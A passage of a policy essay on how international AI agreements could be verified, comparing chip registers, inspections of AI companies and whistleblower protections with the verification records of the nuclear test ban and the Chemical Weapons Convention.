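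As a simplified example, suppose instruments detect 20 suspicious tremors in a year, inspectors choose some of them at random to inspect, and an inspection always identifies a test if there was one.

| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | Chance of detection with three inspections | With seven |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Five | 60 per cent | 92 per cent |

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but neither number is a threshold for adequate monitoring. Whether monitoring is adequate depends on how much harm one undetected test would do, how many tests a cheat would need and how much the cheat fears being caught. Seismologists could improve the estimates in the table but could not say whether 35 per cent was enough. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued at the time that by asking for only seven inspections, the United States had tacitly admitted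 that a treaty needed very few.

The governments never agreed on a number of inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three, and the American and British negotiators said they would accept a narrower ban with none. The treaty they signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and let underground testing continue.

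Daley draws a general lesson from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification that technical evidence limits the plausible answers and politicians choose among them. One dispute was over muffling an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. The method could work, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy and called any remaining risk unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity without anyone noticing.

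Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics less weight than Gallagher does. They think hawks can block agreements only because monitoring strict enough to satisfy them would expose too many secrets. The test-ban talks give each view some support. Khrushchev called more than three inspections a year tantamount to spying, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict. But Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, and the military chiefs wanted to resume testing because they thought the pause was holding back new weapons, an objection that better seismometers would not have met.

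Negotiators on AI would face similar choices. In the earlier example of a country with two million chips, inspectors could leave six times as many chips unaccounted for if they only had to rule out a secret run six times as large. Engineers can say how difficult each standard would be to meet, but governments have to decide how large a secret run is too dangerous to miss. Opponents could also keep describing possible evasions, some of them realistic, and treat each as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

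Daley thinks joint testing before positions harden would limit this tactic. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades from 1976 developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Its ideas became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. Scientists from rival countries can evidently build a shared system long before their governments agree on a treaty.

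Technical work on verification cannot make governments agree. Scientists had designed a system for monitoring a nuclear test ban by 1958, but a comprehensive treaty took another 38 years. In 1999 the US Senate refused to ratify it, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. A process that took two decades would also be far too slow for AI, so Daley wants short cycles of testing, which could begin unofficially. Shih and colleagues took a small step in this direction by examining American and Chinese options for verification, although they reviewed methods rather than testing them together.

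### Is counting AI a category error?

Some critics think this effort is pointless. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and governments can cap. (They acknowledge that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section containing the phrase.) In their view, AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over its inputs: chips, factories, energy and skilled people. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see.

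They are right about uses, for much the same reasons as Vaynman and Volpe. But they also say that computing time is unsuitable for inspections or ceilings, which doesn't follow, because a machine can be useful for everything and still be countable. Their own policy requires a good deal of counting, since they want strict export controls on the whole supply chain, including "the chips already in the wild". A government cannot control those chips without knowing where they are. Under their policy, however, the United States would do the counting without China's consent, which makes the information harder to get.

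Their political objection is harder to answer. They expect China to sign an agreement, cheat, and benefit while American companies obey the law. They note that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the wars and did nothing effective about it. In another paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says that Washington is often reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If that is so, even a perfect register of chips would not save an AI agreement, because inspectors cannot make anyone respond to the breaches they report. Agreeing on the consequences in advance, as Daley proposes, might help, but governments can ignore those promises too.

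Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, writes that an agreement requires the parties to see the same danger, agree that they need to deal with it, and be few enough in number. After the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet leaders feared the same war. In August 2026 Lewis saw nothing comparable for AI. He thought China believed it could manage the risks without a pause, and might enter talks mainly to slow the United States down. He writes that in earlier talks on conventional weapons, China carefully proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

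His argument is valuable mainly because none of these conditions concerns measurement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise argues that in nuclear talks, both sides have to be open to a deal before the design of its verification matters. But they need not be friends, since an analysis in War on the Rocks found that rivals have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as the New Books Network summarises it, argues that political upheaval inside a country can even make agreement possible. Lewis's description of Chinese and American attitudes could therefore go out of date quickly.

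### What a slowdown would have to check

Two weeks after Lewis's article, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

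He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, so they might notice a new training method that would not show up in a chip register. That would help with the problem of algorithmic efficiency, but the plan assumes that the company cooperates, its staff do not hide work from the evaluators, and everyone knows which companies to watch.

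Those assumptions are reasonable inside one country, where courts can punish a company that lies, but much weaker between rivals. Employee-like access is the opposite of filterability, because the evaluators see almost everything and the company must trust them to keep quiet. Anthropic can accept that from an American evaluator such as METR. It is hard to imagine the American government accepting a Chinese team on the same terms, or Beijing accepting an American one. If each country appointed its own evaluators, the other would have to take their word. A neutral body would be better, but Iraq's experience with infiltrated inspection teams shows why a government might not trust one.

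In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a complete halt both infeasible and undesirable. He outlines American legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Abroad, he wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. These two aims conflict over verification, because a country under export controls has a reason to hide how many chips it has obtained, and it would have to disclose that number to a chip register.

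*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an AI Frontiers essay, proposes giving inspectors very broad access to AI companies and treats a lack of political will as the remaining obstacle. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this is partly right. Enough access could settle most doubts about a known company's work, but governments refuse access because of what else it would reveal, and a politician who favoured a slowdown would still face that problem.

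Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work without trust. Good monitoring removes the need to trust a rival's promises, but each side must still trust the other with the information it collects, unless someone builds a filter for that information that both sides believe in. The brakes would also need a trigger that both could observe, and a dangerous result inside a laboratory is much easier to conceal than a data centre.

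So far the United States and China have chosen a measure that requires no inspections. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and each side would decide what to report.

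## Which parts of AI can be verified by counting, and which need other methods?

An AI agreement with inspections would have to treat chips, training runs and finished models separately, because they differ greatly in how well they meet the five tests for a countable anchor. The table shows the results for each stage of making and using a model, with two rows for inference because its results depend on scale.

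| Stage | Necessary? | Can inspectors measure it? | Hard to hide? | Same amount, same danger? | Does a second success need as much? | Better guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip making | Yes, for now | Yes | Yes | No | No, chips last for years | Nuclear |
| Data centres | For large runs | Yes | If large | No | No, the same chips will do | Nuclear |
| Large training runs | For new leading models | Only with continuous records | If large | No | No, copying is enough | Nuclear, until the run ends |
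| Later training | For many new abilities | Poorly | No | No | No | Mostly biological |
| Stored weights | Yes | No | No | Roughly | No | Biological |
| Inference on a large scale | For harm that needs scale | The chips, but not their purpose | Yes | No | Yes | Nuclear |
| Inference on a few chips | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, but that is very little | Biological |
| Research ideas | Yes | No | No | No | No | Biological |

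Even chip making and data centres differ from the nuclear case on the last test, because a cluster that has trained one forbidden model can start training another the same day.

Chip production is the part of AI best suited to counting, partly because inspectors could check the number of chips against the number of memory stacks. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and two or three companies make most of it. If each chip takes six stacks and the memory makers ship 600,000, about 100,000 new chips should appear in the register. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to start by monitoring memory production, processor manufacture and packaging. It would also count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that nobody could falsely report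 chips as broken and keep them.

One proposed check for data centres is to inspect the cables between chips instead of trying to account for all the compute used. Training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so a site with slow cables can serve customers but cannot efficiently train a large model. The check is weaker for reinforcement learning, because generating the model's practice attempts is inference, which a site with slow cables could do.

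The danger of later training depends less on how much compute it uses than on what the training problems teach, so an inspector would have to examine the problems themselves.

Examining a model's finished weights would not establish its potential for harm either. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat. Researchers who study the inside of AI models have no measure of harmful potential that their whole field would accept.

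### How the chemical treaty mixes methods

Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on counting for some things and on different methods for others. The treaty has 193 members and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, largely by how much legitimate use they have. India's NACWC, the government body that deals with the OPCW, publishes the amounts above which inspectors may visit a plant.

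| Group | Example | Civilian use | Plants must declare above, per year | Inspectors may visit above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | 100 g | Any declared plant |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | Modest | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used in industry | Large | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Most of the industry's products | Very large | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

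(Some chemicals within these groups have lower limits.)

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each country to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, a fixed number much like the significant quantity used for nuclear material. At a phosgene plant, inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, but they don't try to account for every kilogram of phosgene.

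The ban is wider than the lists and covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon. Chlorine isn't on any of the lists because industry uses it widely, but filling a bomb with it breaks the treaty.

If one member suspects another, it can request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. Under rules called managed access, the accused state may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, for example by covering equipment. It cannot stop the inspection by itself, because blocking one takes three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. But the inspectorate cannot ask for access to a suspect site on its own initiative, as the think tank FDD (2021) points out, so a member state has to make the accusation.

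The OPCW has been most successful at checking what its members declared. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agent. Chemical companies have also come to tolerate routine inspections. India alone had received 383 by June 2024, according to NACWC. This is useful evidence that AI companies could tolerate inspections, because chemical companies have trade secrets too.

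The record on undeclared weapons is poor. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile for destruction, but its government kept using chemical weapons. In August 2026, about twenty months after that government fell, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs it had never declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports.

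Russia finished destroying its declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a similar poison. Jakob writes in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that there had been no official investigation of his case by December 2021.

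By 2021 no member had requested a challenge inspection, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations. In 2018 the United States and its allies fired missiles at Syrian chemical sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) repeats a question from Paul Walker of Green Cross International, who asked why the Americans had not requested an inspection if they knew enough to pick targets. The right to request an inspection deters very little if nobody uses it. Governments may hold back because they fear that inspectors will find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state, or that a request will expose their intelligence sources.

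Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

An AI treaty could borrow the principle behind the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which is to inspect most closely where legitimate demand is smallest. The lists themselves would be harder to copy because no AI chip has as few lawful uses as sarin, so negotiators would have to sort activities by size. They would also have to revise the lists faster than the convention's members, who added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in June 2020, more than two years after the Skripal attack. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell threefold a year, it would fall ninefold in two years.

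### A halt that starts at sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an unusually detailed AI treaty. It aims to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under US and Chinese leadership. The treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Unauthorised development that breaks these limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove its purpose.

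Under the draft, chips are the main thing to count. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared facility, which may mean moving it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each country must update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an honest small laboratory is unlikely to break the ban by accident. Under the same assumptions, a cheat could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days with 100 hidden chips, or in 12 days with 1,000. The draft's limit is lower than anyone can reliably enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty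 below 100.

Because its threshold is low, the draft can tolerate some of these failures. The threshold was slightly below the compute used to train strong models in mid-2025, and 1,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The draft could probably prevent the largest secret runs, but it would miss some of the smaller runs that it also bans.

Counting would probably fail first for further training of existing models. The draft limits this training to 10²³ FLOP, which 16 unmonitored chips could reach in about 73 days. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had open weights. Instead of doing a large training run, a cheater could download one of these models and improve it on chips that the draft allows outside declared sites. This would be illegal, but it wouldn't show up in the register.

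The draft also restricts research, which nobody can count. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop better methods from making the thresholds less effective. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

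They propose that training runs in the monitored band use only techniques on an approved list, so that an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research, which can't be observed directly. This works only if the cheater declares the run. They also cite American export rules on encryption, in force until 1996, as a precedent for restricting research. The precedent is discouraging, because strong encryption software had spread around the world before the government relaxed the rules.

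The draft's challenge inspections are stronger than the chemical treaty's in one respect, since inspectors must get access within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence, followed by sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

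Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence through inference alone. Once models can, they say, inspectors will have to monitor what the chips are used for, which is much harder than finding out whether a new model is in training. Within a year, that assumption looked weaker. By August 2026, the AI Frontiers essay on a slowdown called automated AI research the most dangerous path and proposed limiting it first.

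### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that rivals would honor any halt, and call a treaty without means of verification "toothless". They expect superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that could give one of them lasting dominance. They want to count chips mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states.

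Under their plan, a company selling high-end chips would need a licence that identifies the chips and the recipient. Trusted owners might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit sites, tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there, and built-in software could disable a chip that left its permitted country. The stated goal is to treat advanced chips the way governments treat enriched uranium.

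They would use spies to watch a rival's training runs rather than count them, supplemented by whatever inspections the rival accepted under threat of sabotage. They would secure model weights against terrorists and insiders who would publish them, but not against another superpower. They consider keeping weights from a superpower implausible, and trying could take years and drive away the Chinese researchers who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies.

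Chip tracking is not well suited to stopping terrorists from using AI, because help with a single attack takes too few chips to show up in a register. Whether terrorists can get the model's weights matters more, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist. The ban is the part of the plan that would fail first, because one developer could defeat it by publishing one file, and open-weight developers have been only months behind the leaders.

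Their reliance on sabotage also requires good information. They say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, a more confident view than Scher and colleagues take of small sites. A government that mistook a commercial data centre for a secret laboratory might attack it, so they suggest letting AI systems inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies. This would be the kind of filter Daley wants, if both sides could trust the AI inspector.

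### Reading the company's own records

Seventeen months later, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety argued in the AI Frontiers essay that a halt could be verified with existing methods. They call their premise whole-lab inspection and credit Hendrycks with suggesting it.

Counting chips would supplement inspections inside AI companies. Governments would make the main chip suppliers hand over their production and sales records, then compare the total with the chips at declared sites. American and Chinese inspectors would read the AI companies' work logs, code, internal messages and records of experiments. Companies already keep much of this material. They log their computing jobs, and most, according to the essay, record employees' screens and keystrokes. AI agents could search the records for signs of a violation.

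This access would allow rules that a chip count cannot check. Inspectors could test a model before and after later training and forbid its release if its abilities had risen too much. A more efficient training method would not weaken this rule, because it limits the ability gained. Inspectors could also approve training in medicine but not in general coding, or limit how long AI agents do research without supervision. Of the three plans, this one deals best with later training and research, provided the work happens where the inspectors are.

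Verification would most likely fail first at an undeclared laboratory. A government could keep its well-known companies open to inspection while a small team worked elsewhere on unregistered chips. Checking chips against suppliers' records is meant to prevent this, but the check is only as reliable as the records, and China increasingly makes its own chips.

One objection is that inspectors would steal secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that rivals can already get most of them, because staff change jobs, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on the company's messaging system. This may well be true of many methods, but an inspector with full access would learn much more than a spy with one source. Sharing these secrets would help verification, because a developer could no longer hide a tenfold gain in efficiency, but it would also give both sides the more efficient method.

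If either country refused access, the essay's plan would fall back on export controls, cyberattacks on training runs and sabotage of chip suppliers. All three plans rely on some form of coercion when verification fails, which makes false accusations dangerous, as Iraq's missing growth medium showed.

### When there is nothing to count

Someone using a model that fits on a gaming graphics card may still need outside help to do harm. Building a virus from its genetic sequence, for example, usually requires ordering DNA, and many DNA suppliers check both the customer and the sequence. These checks work regardless of which model the person used for advice or how many copies of it exist. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to make similar checks, so that a virologist who proves her identity could get access to dangerous capabilities but an anonymous user could not. Supplier checks are much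 less useful against hacking, which needs no physical ingredients, or against someone who already has the model and the chips.

Investigations can help after prevention has failed. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack. National Defense University says this mechanism is now mainly for biological cases, since the OPCW handles most chemical ones. The Secretary-General last used it for a chemical case in 2013, at the request of Syria, which had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

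AI has no equivalent body. If an attacker had used a company's service, investigators could learn a lot from the company's logs, but the developer of an open-weight model would have no logs of its use on private hardware. Still, the prospect of blame might discourage governments from using or supplying a model for an attack.

Insiders are the best hope of discovering secret research. Scher and colleagues would cancel secrecy contracts that stop people from reporting violations, protect their families and offer them asylum. How much this would achieve depends on how willing people are to talk. If each of 200 people in a secret laboratory had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is

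1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

The Soviet biological programme suggests a much lower rate of exposure. Its staff had worked several hundred thousand person-years before one decisive informant, Pasechnik, defected. At that rate, a laboratory of 200 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being exposed in a decade. AI researchers would probably talk more readily, because Soviet scientists could hardly travel and many knew only their own part of the work. But a government planning to cheat would choose its staff carefully and watch them.

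Norms have some effect even without inspectors. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers may accept limits on their own work. Most AI researchers want legal, well-paid jobs, so a ban on funding and publishing dangerous work would stop many of them from doing it, even without inspection. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal arms control on military AI and that governments could start by voluntarily sharing information about what they are building. The norm against biological weapons did not restrain the Soviet Union, but a norm against publishing dangerous model weights should be easier to uphold because everyone can see a breach.

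Defences affect how much verification a treaty needs, although they do not verify anything themselves. Companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests and can filter their inputs and outputs, but these safeguards work only on models the company still controls. Once a model is released, defenders have to protect the potential targets through software patches, vaccines and early detection of outbreaks. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in both bioterrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, and Scher and colleagues expect dangerous delays even where defenders eventually win. Defences may therefore be too slow to replace limits on AI. They can still reduce the harm from a violation that inspectors miss, so a country that can patch its power grid within days can accept a less complete chip register than one that needs a year.
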